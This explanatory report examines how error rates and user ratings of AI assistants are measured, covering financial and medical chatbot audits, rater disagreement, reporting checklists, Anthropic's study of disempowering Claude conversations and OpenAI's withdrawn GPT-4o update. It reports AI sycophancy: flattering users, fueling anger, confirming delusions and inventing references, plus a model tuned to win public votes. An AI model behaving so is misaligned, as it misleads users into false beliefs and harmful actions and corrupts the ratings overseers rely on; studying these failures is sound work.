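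ChatGPT and Meta AI referred someone who couldn't pay their mortgage to American services, while Gemini suggested Australia's National Debt Helpline. On payday loans, Gemini and Meta AI warned about high interest and the risk of a debt trap. ChatGPT listed pros and cons, with quick access to cash and no credit check among the pros.

Those statements are true of many payday loans, so a fact-checker who checked each sentence might pass the whole list. One of the counsellors, Ally Stuart, called this kind of balance "fundamentally dangerous" for people already in hardship, because they may be too desperate to weigh the long-term cost. The other, Arthur Lee, said that if someone asked about a payday loan to buy food, he would want to talk about emergency food relief. An accurate answer about the loan alone could omit the most useful information.

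### All-or-nothing marking

For *Artificial Authority* (2026), Saturn, a British company that sells AI to financial advisers, put 121 questions to 18 models, five times each. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, which avoids the problem of composite scores.

By that standard, the 17 models still in use failed 57% of the time (Randall, 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*). The best, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning switched on, failed 39% of the time. Free models failed 63% of the time, compared with 49% for paid ones. On hard questions, which combined several tax rules and needed precise figures, the failure rate was 88%.

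The title of Randall's article is misleading, because most of the failures were incomplete answers. About 18% of failures left out a required figure, limit or deadline, and another 37% were incomplete in other ways. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures and outdated guidance 2.3%. If those proportions hold for the current models, roughly 32% of all answers failed for being incomplete, 3.5% for inventing a rule and 1.3% for using outdated guidance.

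Strict marking, which fails an answer if any required item is wrong, can make a fairly good assistant look bad. Suppose each question has ten required items and an assistant gets each one right 92% of the time, independently. It would pass only 43% of the questions (0.92^10), the same as the average in Saturn's test. A marker who gave partial credit would score the same answers at 92%.

Which figure is more appropriate depends on the purpose. An answer that omits a tax deadline can cost the user as much as one that misstates it, so Saturn's standard makes sense where every item matters. But Saturn wrote the lists of required items, and its customers are advisers who compete with chatbots, so it had some interest in making the lists long.

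### Tax returns and investments

A tax return needs less judgment to mark because each line has a right number. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) checks American tax returns calculated by models against the output of a conventional tax program. It was designed for models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. A return counts as correct only if every line checked matches exactly, though the benchmark also reports how many returns come within $5 on every line.

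Each model attempts a return four times, which shows both how often it is right at least once and how often it is right every time. For a model that is right half the time, with independent attempts, those chances are 94% and 6%. A taxpayer who asks once and files the result has a 50% chance of a correct return, so reporting only the 94% figure would be far too reassuring.

*IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026) reports that wrong answers from the US Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) automated chatbots could lead taxpayers to file incorrect returns. The Treasury's inspector general for tax found that the agency's data on the chatbots' performance is unreliable, according to *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026). The IRS therefore has trouble telling whether the chatbots work.

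Investment advice has no single right answer, but it should depend on who is asking. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that models based their recommendations mostly on how much risk clients said they would tolerate. Clients' age, income, need for ready cash and how soon they needed the money made little difference, although all four are central to whether an investment is suitable.

Tests like those by Which?, in which experts mark one answer at a time, would miss advice that stays the same when it should change with the client. Suppose a 30-year-old and a 64-year-old about to retire both say they are comfortable with risk, and both receive the same portfolio, mostly in shares. An expert who saw only the answer given to the younger person might give it full marks. To find the fault, someone has to change one fact about the client and compare the answers. Web search didn't solve the problem,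 and made the recommendations more similar across clients.

Clients may not notice unsuitable advice either. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, the study in which people preferred the extroverted adviser, also compared a generic adviser with a personalized one. Both ran on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model, in late 2024. Participants played an investor with three preferences, such as regular dividends, and ranked four shares after discussing them with each adviser. A financial expert had already scored the shares by how many preferences each met.

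The researchers measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (same order). Agreement averaged 0.11 with the generic adviser and 0.31 with the personalized one. Participants rated the personalized adviser significantly higher on only one of seven questions, about whether it provided the financial knowledge they needed. The researchers conclude that people trusted the worse adviser as much as the better one. But with 29 participants, the overall improvement in the rankings wasn't statistically significant either.

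The difference was clearer within the personalized group. When the adviser had correctly understood most of the investor's preferences, agreement with the expert was 0.48. When it hadn't, agreement was −0.23, so participants tended to favor the wrong shares. The published averages imply that these participants, only about eight people, still rated their satisfaction at about 5.4 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for the others. They rated the adviser's suggestions lower, at about 4.8 compared with 5.8, so some may have sensed that the advice didn't fit.

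## Why measured error rates vary so widely

Published error rates for AI assistants range from a few percent to well over half, sometimes for the same assistant on the same subject. Some of this variation reflects real differences between models, but a lot of it comes from how researchers choose questions, mark answers and count the results. One audit of Microsoft's Copilot produced very different figures for the same answers.

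### The 22% headline

Andrikyan, Sametinger and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines*, tested the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, now called Copilot. In April 2023, they asked it ten common patient questions about each of the 50 drugs that American doctors prescribe most to outpatients. They split the 500 answers into statements and compared these with the drug information site drugs.com. Accuracy averaged 88.7% and completeness 76.7%. Some of the same researchers later used this method in their audit of cancer-drug answers.

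The number in the headlines was much more alarming. Pernet (2024), in *AI Medical Advice Risks*, reported a "22% Harm Rate with Copilot Use". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 838* includes a headline warning that Copilot's medical advice may cause severe harm "at least 22% of the time".

The 22% comes from a separate exercise. Three of the researchers picked 20 of the 500 answers because they were inaccurate, incomplete or potentially dangerous. The paper's seven authors, all experts in medication safety, then rated how much harm each answer could do. They chose "death or severe harm" in 22% of their 140 ratings.

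Those 20 answers are 4% of the 500. If none of the other 480 was dangerous, about 0.9% of all the answers (22% of 4%) could have caused severe harm or death.

The true rate is unknown because the experts rated only 20 of the 500 answers. Of the 484 answers that the researchers could score for accuracy, 126 contained something false or only partly true, so the experts didn't rate at least 106 flawed answers. If the 126 were dangerous at the same rate as the chosen 20, and no other answers were dangerous, the rate for all 500 would be about 5.5%. Omissions could raise it. A random sample of 20 would have allowed a direct but very rough estimate for all 500.

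An editorial in the same journal described the 20 answers as potential worst cases that don't represent the rest. It also noted that the experts agreed poorly, with reliability scores of 0.19 to 0.20.

The press release from BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, explained how the researchers chose the 20 answers. But Windows Central's *42% of AI answers were considered to lead to moderate or mild* (2024), the story behind the "at least 22%" headline, omits this explanation. The AI Incident Database also applies the 22% to Copilot's responses in general.

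### Ordinary, hard and misleading questions

Even within the Copilot audit, the results depended heavily on the question. The typical answer covered everything in the reference material for five of the ten questions, but average completeness was 22.7% for "What do I have to consider when taking the drug?" If all the questions had been as broad as that one, the same chatbot would have scored far lower.

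Those were ordinary questions about common drugs. Dash, Thapa and colleagues (2023) used much harder ones in *Evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for supporting real-world information needs*. Their 66 questions came from physicians who had asked a Stanford service to analyse the records of similar patients, because good published evidence was lacking. A model that answers most patients' questions well could fail many of these.

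Some researchers write questions to provoke mistakes, as in the BMJ Open audit that found half of chatbots' answers problematic. Such questions expose weaknesses quickly, but the resulting error rate doesn't apply to everyday use.

*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes a more informative design. The researchers gave five models the same 200 diagnostic scenarios with neutral cues and with misleading ones. Comparing the two sets of answers shows how much the misleading cues matter, which misleading questions alone can't show.

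To estimate an everyday error rate, researchers would need to sample real questions in proportion to how often people ask them. Even a list of common questions doesn't do this if it gives a question asked by thousands of people the same weight as one asked by ten.

### What counts as an error

The accuracy results for 484 Copilot answers give at least three valid error rates, depending on how errors are counted. The average accuracy of 88.7% suggests that 11.3% of the content was wrong, with partly true statements counted as half wrong. But 26.0% of the answers contained at least one statement that was not fully accurate, and only 3.3% were wrong in every statement the researchers could check.

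None of them counts omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark.

Here is an invented set of 100 answers, with the number that readers approve when they first read them.

| Type of answer | Number | Approved by readers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 60 | 48 |
| Correct, but missing something the reader needs | 25 | 20 |
| Main advice correct and complete, with a minor false statement | 10 | 8 |
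| Main advice wrong | 5 | 3 |

Readers approve 79 of the 100 answers. Three teams of experts now mark the same answers under different rules.

| An answer is wrong if | Error rate | Well-rated error share |
|---|---|---|
| Its main advice is wrong | 5% | 3 of 79, or 3.8% |
| It contains any false statement | 15% | 11 of 79, or 13.9% |
| It contains any false statement or leaves out something needed | 40% | 31 of 79, or 39.2% |

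The error rate and the well-rated error share both rise roughly eightfold or more from the top row to the bottom, even though the answers and the readers' ratings are the same in every row.

The strictest rule counts a wrong storage temperature the same as a fatal dose, so it can hide an improvement in the errors that matter most. But if four of the 25 incomplete answers failed to tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, both of the more lenient rules would pass all four. Reporting the three counts separately would avoid having to choose one rule, and would be much more useful than a composite score that also gives credit for clear writing.

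### The reference standard can be wrong or unsuitable

Even when answers are marked against a published source, faults in that source can affect the measured error rate. Andrikyan and colleagues acknowledge that vague statements on drugs.com may have lowered some of Copilot's scores. They also could not use the site to check statements on points it didn't cover.

Dash and colleagues used an even more debatable reference standard. Twelve physicians judged whether each model's answer was similar to the Stanford service's report and would lead them to take the same action. The table includes a verdict only when at least seven physicians agreed.

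| Majority verdict | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the report | 8 | 13 |
| Disagrees with the report | 20 | 15 |
| Impossible to assess | 9 | 3 |
| No majority | 29 | 35 |

GPT-4's error rate is 80% if an answer counts as wrong unless most physicians say it agrees with the report. The rate drops to 23% if an answer counts as wrong only when most physicians say it disagrees with the report.

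Either figure could be misleading. The reports summarized one hospital's patient records, which the models could not see, and some reports covered too few patients to answer the question. A model could summarize published research soundly and still disagree with the report. Dash and colleagues therefore warn that an answer may still be useful when it disagrees with the report, and that agreement may be falsely reassuring.

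Many audits have no external standard. In *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025) reviewed 137 studies. In 89 of them (65%), the investigators judged answers by their own opinion without citing a source. Only 21 used clinical guidelines. Expert opinion can be better than an outdated guideline, but another team can't check it the way they could check a guideline.

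### Twelve physicians, almost no agreement on harm

Dash and colleagues also asked the physicians whether any part of each answer was wrong enough that it could harm a patient. No answer seemed harmful to a majority of the physicians, but for each model, at least one physician saw possible harm in 22 of the 66 answers. The harm rate is therefore 0% under a majority rule and 33% if one physician's concern is enough.

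Their kappa was only 0.09. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what we would expect by chance:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Suppose each physician calls 5% of answers harmful. Two physicians who chose those answers at random would agree 90.5% of the time, because both would usually say "not harmful". A kappa of 0.09 would raise their agreement only to about 91.4%. The physicians in the study could therefore agree that most answers were safe but hardly agree on which ones were harmful.

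Some physicians also defined harm differently. Nine of GPT-4's answers cited partly or wholly invented references, and some physicians considered this harmful in itself. Seven of those nine answers were flagged by at least one physician, compared with 15 of the other 57. Dash and colleagues deliberately gave no guidance on such cases, because a doctor reading a chatbot's answer at work would have none either.

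More specific instructions may help raters agree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed physicians' judgments from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. At least two physicians had judged whether each answer met one stated criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases, which implies a kappa of just under 0.4. That is much higher than 0.09, though the questions and answers were also different.

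The remaining disagreement was concentrated in borderline answers, while physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad ones. Little of it came from a few unusually strict or lenient physicians. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers hardly changed the disagreement rate.

Missing context and ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. This suggests that audit designers could reduce disagreement somewhat by writing clearer questions, although these two problems explained only about 3% of the variation.

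Results can also change when markers know the source of an answer. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who knew they were marking an AI's answers gave them lower marks than blind markers did.

### Old models and unstated settings

Andrikyan and colleagues published their results in October 2024, 18 months after collecting the answers. They argued that the risks still applied because newer versions also generate text by a partly random process. That is a reason to expect some errors from newer versions, but not the same number.

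Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, examined 11,628 medical papers about language models. The average delay between the release of the newest model a paper named and the paper's publication grew from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in spring 2026.

Randomized trials, usually the strongest kind of evidence, tested especially old models. The typical trial appeared 21 months after its model's release, compared with three months for the typical preprint (a paper posted before peer review). About 62% of the trials tested model families that their developers had stopped updating, which seems to explain the delay better than slow research does. Trials of families still in development were no further behind than other studies, though there were only 22 such trials.

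Researchers also often test a weaker model than the best one available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models tested in thousands of papers with the strongest public model at the time of testing. The typical gap was about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But many of the test dates were estimates, because only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave one. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scorable model, the typical gap was about a third as large.

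Testing a weaker model makes sense if it is the one people use. An audit of GPT-4o mini, for example, could tell us a lot about the answers that users of a free product received in 2024. But citing the result as a fact about AI in general is misleading. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of abstracts describe their conclusions in terms of "AI", which makes this mistake easier.

Settings can affect measured error rates as much as the choice of model does. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, an October 2026 audit of answers about heart failure, tested Perplexity and Copilot with web search, but ChatGPT and DeepSeek without it. The researchers acknowledge that this prevents them from attributing the differences to the models alone. A reader choosing between Perplexity and ChatGPT with search would learn little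 from the ranking.

### One question or a conversation

Most audits grade one reply to one complete question. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, an August 2026 audit about vascular disease and surgery, put 22 questions to five chatbots and graded only the first reply to each question. The researchers say they did not measure how much the answers would vary if someone asked again.

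A conversation could lower or raise the error rate. The user might ask a follow-up question that brings out a missing warning, or leave out the most important symptom. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the same models named a relevant condition much less often in chats with real people than when they received the whole scenario.

Asking each question only once also makes the measured error rate depend heavily on chance. *Benchmarking Generative AI Chatbots in Preventive Medicine* (October 2026) covers only 15 questions, which each chatbot answered once. A chatbot that made no errors on 15 questions could still have a true error rate of up to about 18%. Adding more chatbots wouldn't make that estimate more precise, because each would answer the same 15 questions.

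### Possible harm and observed harm

Experts in the study by Andrikyan and colleagues rated the severity of possible harm separately from its likelihood. For severity, 22% of ratings were for death or severe harm. For the likelihood of any harm, only 3% of ratings were high and 29% were medium, with the rest split evenly between low likelihood and no harm. The published figures don't show how likely the severe harms were.

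An answer can be accurate and still seem harmful to experts. When asked about interactions with simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, Copilot replied that 295 drugs interact with it and that some interactions can be life-threatening. The researchers cite this answer as one that could frighten patients into neglecting their treatment, but auditing the text can't show whether patients would react that way.

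Even organizations that track AI harms have trouble distinguishing potential harm from actual harm. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Provides Dangerous Medical Advice* (2024), an entry in its AI incident monitor, labels one news article about the study a "hazard" because nobody reported harm to a real patient, but labels another an "incident", the category for harm that has occurred. The AI Incident Database also lists the study as an incident. It uses the date April 2024, when the researchers submitted their paper, a year after Copilot wrote the answers.

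Measuring how often answers actually harm people would require following those who received them, recording what they did, and working out whether they would have been harmed anyway. The observed rate would probably be lower than the rate of potentially harmful answers, because some people would ignore the advice and others would follow it without being harmed. But it could include harms that the experts hadn't imagined.

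### What audits leave out, and what they should report

Many audits don't report enough for readers to make these distinctions. Of the 137 studies that Huo and colleagues reviewed, only 54 gave the date of the questions, 16 reported blinding the markers, and 65 published the chatbots' answers in full. The researchers concluded that 99.3% had not identified the model adequately.

That last figure also depends on a strict marking rule. At least 59 of the studies specified whether they had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which is incomplete but useful information. Bin Tareaf and colleagues used a looser standard, accepting a version, an access date or a similar detail, and found that 67.8% of papers that named a model met it. The share rose from 38.4% in 2023 to 73.5% in 2026, so reporting seems to be improving.

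*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) found similar problems in 71 studies in which people marked medical answers. By its classification, 56 assessed accuracy, 37 assessed completeness and only 12 assessed potential harm. In 22 of the studies, only one or two people marked the answers. Teams also used the same word for different things, so "usefulness" could mean relevance, completeness or clarity.

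Averaging such studies doesn't remove the differences between them. *ChatGPT provides accurate and safe responses to patient questions on hip arthroscopy*, a 2026 meta-analysis, combines eight studies of versions from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.0. The studies each used 10 to 30 questions and two to ten markers, and they scored answers on several different scales. The meta-analysis concludes that the answers were accurate and safe but varied in completeness. That conclusion is more useful than any pooled percentage, which would not describe any particular version of ChatGPT.

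The main attempt to standardize reporting is CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, presented in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (2025). Huo, Collins and colleagues developed it from the review of 137 studies, a survey that 531 people completed and meetings of a 48-member panel. Six journals published it at the same time, according to the EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines for health research.

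CHART has 12 items, with 39 subitems. They include the model's version, the date and place of each query, the exact prompts, all the answers, the reference standard, how many people graded the answers, and whether the graders knew which chatbot they were grading. Researchers should also explain how they chose the sample size, describe how wrong answers differed from the standard, and report any potentially harmful answers.

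An audit that follows the CHART guideline is easier to judge but can still be unsound, because researchers could complete every item after testing ten badly chosen questions. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, one such audit from August 2026, cautions that its findings are not evidence of what happens to patients.

CHART has no separate item for whether web search or extended reasoning was on. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, partly to fill this gap. Of the papers on reasoning models that they could read in full, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on.

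Before anyone compares one audit's error rate with another's, both audits need to report:

- where the questions came from, and whether they were ordinary, difficult or misleading
- the model, its version, the test date, and whether search and reasoning were on
- how many questions the researchers asked, how often they repeated each one, and whether they allowed follow-up questions
- the reference standard, and separate counts of answers with minor false statements, wrong main advice and important omissions
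- who marked the answers, what they knew about the source, how well they agreed, and how the researchers combined their verdicts
- which answers each percentage covers, and whether any harm was possible or observed

Even then, the two rates may not be comparable, because one team may have counted omissions and the other may not have. If both teams published every answer with its individual marks, someone else could apply the same rule to both sets.

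## Ratings and later regret among real users

Most people in the studies so far judged answers because a researcher asked them to. Users of a real assistant rate an answer only when they feel like it, and few do, so their ratings are weak evidence of what the other users think.

### How few people rate

In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 people had about 6,300 conversations with a coding assistant called Cider Chat over nine weeks. They clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), in about 2% of conversations. *UXBench* (2026) also found that likes and dislikes were extremely rare in a random sample of 400,000 turns, probably because rating an answer does almost nothing to help users finish their task.

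*UXBench* therefore adds behavioral signs of dissatisfaction, such as moving on too fast to have read the answer, complaining, or asking nearly the same question again. These signs cover many more users, but someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to show them, so they are no better than a thumbs-down for finding convincing mistakes.

People also give feedback in what they type. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined two public collections of chats, WildChat and LMSYS, and found that negative feedback was common in later messages and positive feedback was rare. By contrast, about 80% of thumbs ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude are positive. Differences between the assistants and users may explain some of this gap, but users also have more reason to type complaints than praise, because a complaint may get them a better answer.

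Small differences in who leaves a rating can greatly change the share of ratings that are positive. Suppose 700 of 1,000 conversations satisfy the user and 300 don't.

| Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 14 | 3 | 82% |
| 2% | 2% | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| 1% | 2% | 7 | 6 | 54% |

These rates are invented, but the 2% rate is similar to Cider Chat's. A developer who saw only the clicks could not tell which row applied.

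### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of this kind, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for "disempowerment", which they define as a conversation leaving someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or having acted against their own values.

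A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for these outcomes:

- **Reality distortion:** Claude could give the user false beliefs. In severe cases, it confirms a delusion or makes up information.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user hands moral judgments to Claude, for example by repeatedly asking whether a partner is a bad person.
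- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions, for example by having Claude write every message to someone they are dating.

Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations where the question rarely comes up, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Software grouped and summarized the results so the researchers could study patterns without reading users' chats.

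Anthropic reports severe potential in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

The severe rates are uncertain because severe conversations are so rare that even a low error rate can greatly change the count. In a validation test, more than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rating that close could still call a moderate case severe. The rate for reality distortion corresponds to about 1,140 severe conversations. If the classifier wrongly labeled 1 in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, it would add 750 false ones. The first filter, however,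 lowers the count, because it missed slightly over 10% of the relevant conversations in testing.

None of these figures is an error rate, either. The figure for reality distortion comes closest, but the most common mechanism there was flattering agreement with what the user already believed, followed by unjustified precision about things nobody could know. Fabrication was less common. The other two types can occur without Claude being wrong about anything.

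In an example from a separate part of the study, a parent asks whether to give in to a three-year-old who is screaming because the television is off. Two answers both advise holding firm and suggest nearly the same words to say. The researchers' grader marked one as disempowering because it simply gave instructions, and passed the other, which added that the parent knew the child best. Many parents would reasonably prefer the first. A preference model (another name for a reward model) also scored the first answer higher, at 1.25 compared with 0.56. Across 360 such prompts, though, picking the answers that the preference model scored highest did not change the share of disempowering ones much.

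### What users thought of these conversations

Sharma and colleagues compared these patterns with ratings using a different sample, of 563,612 conversations that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The monthly figure ranged from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in July and October 2025.

For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher thumbs-up rate than this baseline. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate relationship advice more generously than code.

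If we count flagged conversations as "wrong" and all others as "right", this result puts the ratio *f*/*t* above 1, compared with about 0.7 to 0.9 in the earlier experiments. A thumbs-up here is therefore weak evidence that something is wrong. The evidence can't be strong because a thumbs-up rate cannot exceed 100%, so with a baseline of 79.8% and flagged conversations making up less than a tenth of the sample, the ratio is at most about 1.3.

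The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, which they call "actualized" disempowerment. In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations (about 720) showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% (about 270) showed signs that a user had taken an action that wasn't true to their values. For beliefs, that is about one for every ten conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, and for actions, about one for every 50.

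Some of these users came to believe intelligence agencies were watching them, and ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Others sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then came back to complain. One summary of such complaints includes the phrase "I should have listened to my own intuition".

In the rated sample, approval was well below the baseline when users appeared to have acted on Claude's scripts or adopted its value judgments, but above the baseline when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

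This is partly a comparison between ratings at reading time and ratings in hindsight. Someone who sends the message, loses the relationship and returns to click thumbs-down has rated the advice after seeing how it turned out. But the result also follows partly from how the groups are defined. The signs of a regrettable action often include the user saying they regret it, and people who say that are likely to give a bad rating. The signs of a false belief include remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which are already close to a thumbs-up. A user who dropped a false belief a month later without saying so would not appear in either group.

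The result for value judgments may also be based on very few cases, since the December sample contained no detected cases of that type.

The finding about false beliefs still matters because it shows a limit of ratings in hindsight. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, customers expressed regret after someone told them that the product lacked the feature they needed. A user who wrongly believes that the neighbors are spying on them isn't corrected by anyone they trust, so they act on the belief and still rate the conversation well.

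### Who rated, and what a transcript leaves out

People who rated their conversations may have differed from other Claude users in ways that affect these comparisons. Anthropic expects the rated sample to contain too many conversations that were notably good or bad. If people who confide in Claude about their private lives are especially likely to click thumbs-up when pleased, their conversations could have a higher thumbs-up rate without being more satisfying on average.

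The same problem affects the trend over time. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Claude may have changed, or its users may have become more willing to discuss personal matters. Better models may also have given users fewer coding failures to report, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of what they rated. Sharma and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations.

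They also could not follow a user from one conversation to the next. If someone regretted taking Claude's advice but did not say so in that conversation, the transcript looks the same as one in which the advice worked. The researchers therefore think their counts of actualized harm are probably minimums. That is plausible, although Opus 4.5 may also have misread some conversations as showing harm. The researchers also could not see what would have happened without Claude. A person who sends an angry message that Claude drafted might have sent an angrier one alone.

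### Fifty conversations checked for facts

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, fact-checked conversations that users had rated, which Sharma and colleagues did not do. They used PRISM, a dataset for which 1,500 people in 75 countries described what they wanted from AI and then, in late 2023, chatted with language models and chose between their answers. 49% of participants mentioned truthfulness when asked what principles an AI should follow, more than twice as many as mentioned anything else.

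The researchers took 50 conversations at random and spent up to 30 minutes checking each factual claim. Most conversations contained none, because people had asked for recipes, travel ideas, emotional support or opinions. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user chose the option with the most mistakes.

Most of the errors were plausible. Some numbers were slightly off, and some book titles were invented but credited to real authors. Other errors were false statistics that even reputable sources repeat, so a user who looked them up might have found them confirmed. Two errors concerned health, including an underestimate of how many American women die from pregnancy.

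The sample is far too small to give a useful rate. Nine out of 12 is 75%, but the true share for conversations like these could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The two bad choices are even harder to interpret, because the paper doesn't report how many users had a choice between a more accurate and a less accurate answer, and someone choosing at random would sometimes pick the worst one. The check shows that users sometimes choose the less accurate answer, but not that they tend to.

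Two other conversations show why the same answer can get very different ratings. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Users like this approve fewer wrong answers (a lower *f*). Another user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and considered the factually correct replies propaganda. Users like this approve fewer right answers (a lower *t*). Both might say they want truthfulness, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people mean different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, while others wanted views that experts or the public reject.

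### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users and compared it with the existing version on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. These measures suggested that users liked the update. The results of OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behavior also looked good.

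The only warning came from some of the expert testers, who thought the model "felt" slightly off after talking with it. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks didn't test for it. The company gave more weight to the good numbers and released the model.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

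The update therefore drew both favorable ratings and complaints within a short time. OpenAI doesn't explain why, and it published no approval rates, so we can't tell how much better users rated the update or whether the later complaints came from a small minority. Perhaps praise for a plan is pleasant the first time but becomes suspicious once users notice that every plan gets the same praise. Averaging ratings of individual answers would miss that change.

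None of the three user measures recorded whether an answer was right or what the user did next. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when user measures look good.

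That is a sensible response, but one case where the testers' unease was justified doesn't show how reliable such unease is. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine.

### Public voting sites

Companies also compare models through public votes. On LMArena, the site whose coding votes Zhong and colleagues analysed, visitors write their own questions. They may therefore know enough to judge the answers, but they don't have to check them.

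Voters tend to favor answers that are longer and have more headings, lists and bold type. LMArena tries to correct for this in the statistical method that turns votes into scores. The method normally explains each vote by the difference in strength between the two AI models. The corrected version also includes the differences in length and formatting, so a model gets less credit for wins that its style could explain.

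The correction can change a model's rank a lot, but the votes still don't measure accuracy. It reduces the advantage of a long answer whether the answer is right or wrong. It could even put a good answer at a disadvantage if the answer is longer because it includes a necessary warning, such as the sentence missing from Wu's spraying plan.

Developers can also tune a model to appeal to voters. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick adapted for conversation on LMArena, where it ranked near the top. The publicly released version later ranked far lower. A user who chose Llama 4 because of the first ranking would have received a different model from the one people had voted for.

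### Asking people weeks later

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied 2,302 British adults. Most had a 20-minute conversation with the original May 2024 version of GPT-4o about their own health, career or relationships, while a control group talked with it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned to report whether they had followed its advice and how they were doing.

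Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The stakes of the advice had no detectable effect on whether people followed it, and more than 60% followed advice that an AI grader rated as high-stakes. When the problem was very severe, 62% followed the advice.

These rates are high, but they are self-reported, and people may have wanted to please the researchers or misremembered what they did. "Following" could also mean anything from going for a walk to leaving a job.

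Following the advice did not clearly leave people better off. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than people who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was just as true in the hobby group, so it may only mean that people who are ready to make changes tend to feel better.

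Participants also answered a question close to a rating in hindsight, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" Those who had followed the advice scored it about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The gap was again the same in the control group, which received advice about hobbies, so the higher scores don't by themselves show that GPT-4o's advice helped people with their personal problems.

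Every participant talked with a chatbot, so the study can't show whether advice from GPT-4o was better or worse than advice from a friend or no conversation.

The study by Luettgau and colleagues also can't show how often bad advice hurts people, because it deliberately kept harmful advice out. A second model checked every reply, and the system replaced any it flagged. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies and judged 0.09% of all replies potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants, or just under 1%, would have seen at least one. Nobody checked the remaining advice for accuracy, so some of the 75.6% may have followed advice that was wrong but not dangerous enough to remove.

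In every group, including the control group, about 6% to 8% of people had noticeably worse anxiety or depression. In a study of this size, well over 100 people would get worse after talking with a chatbot even if the conversations caused none of the declines. Stories of such declines therefore don't show on their own that the chatbot was the cause.

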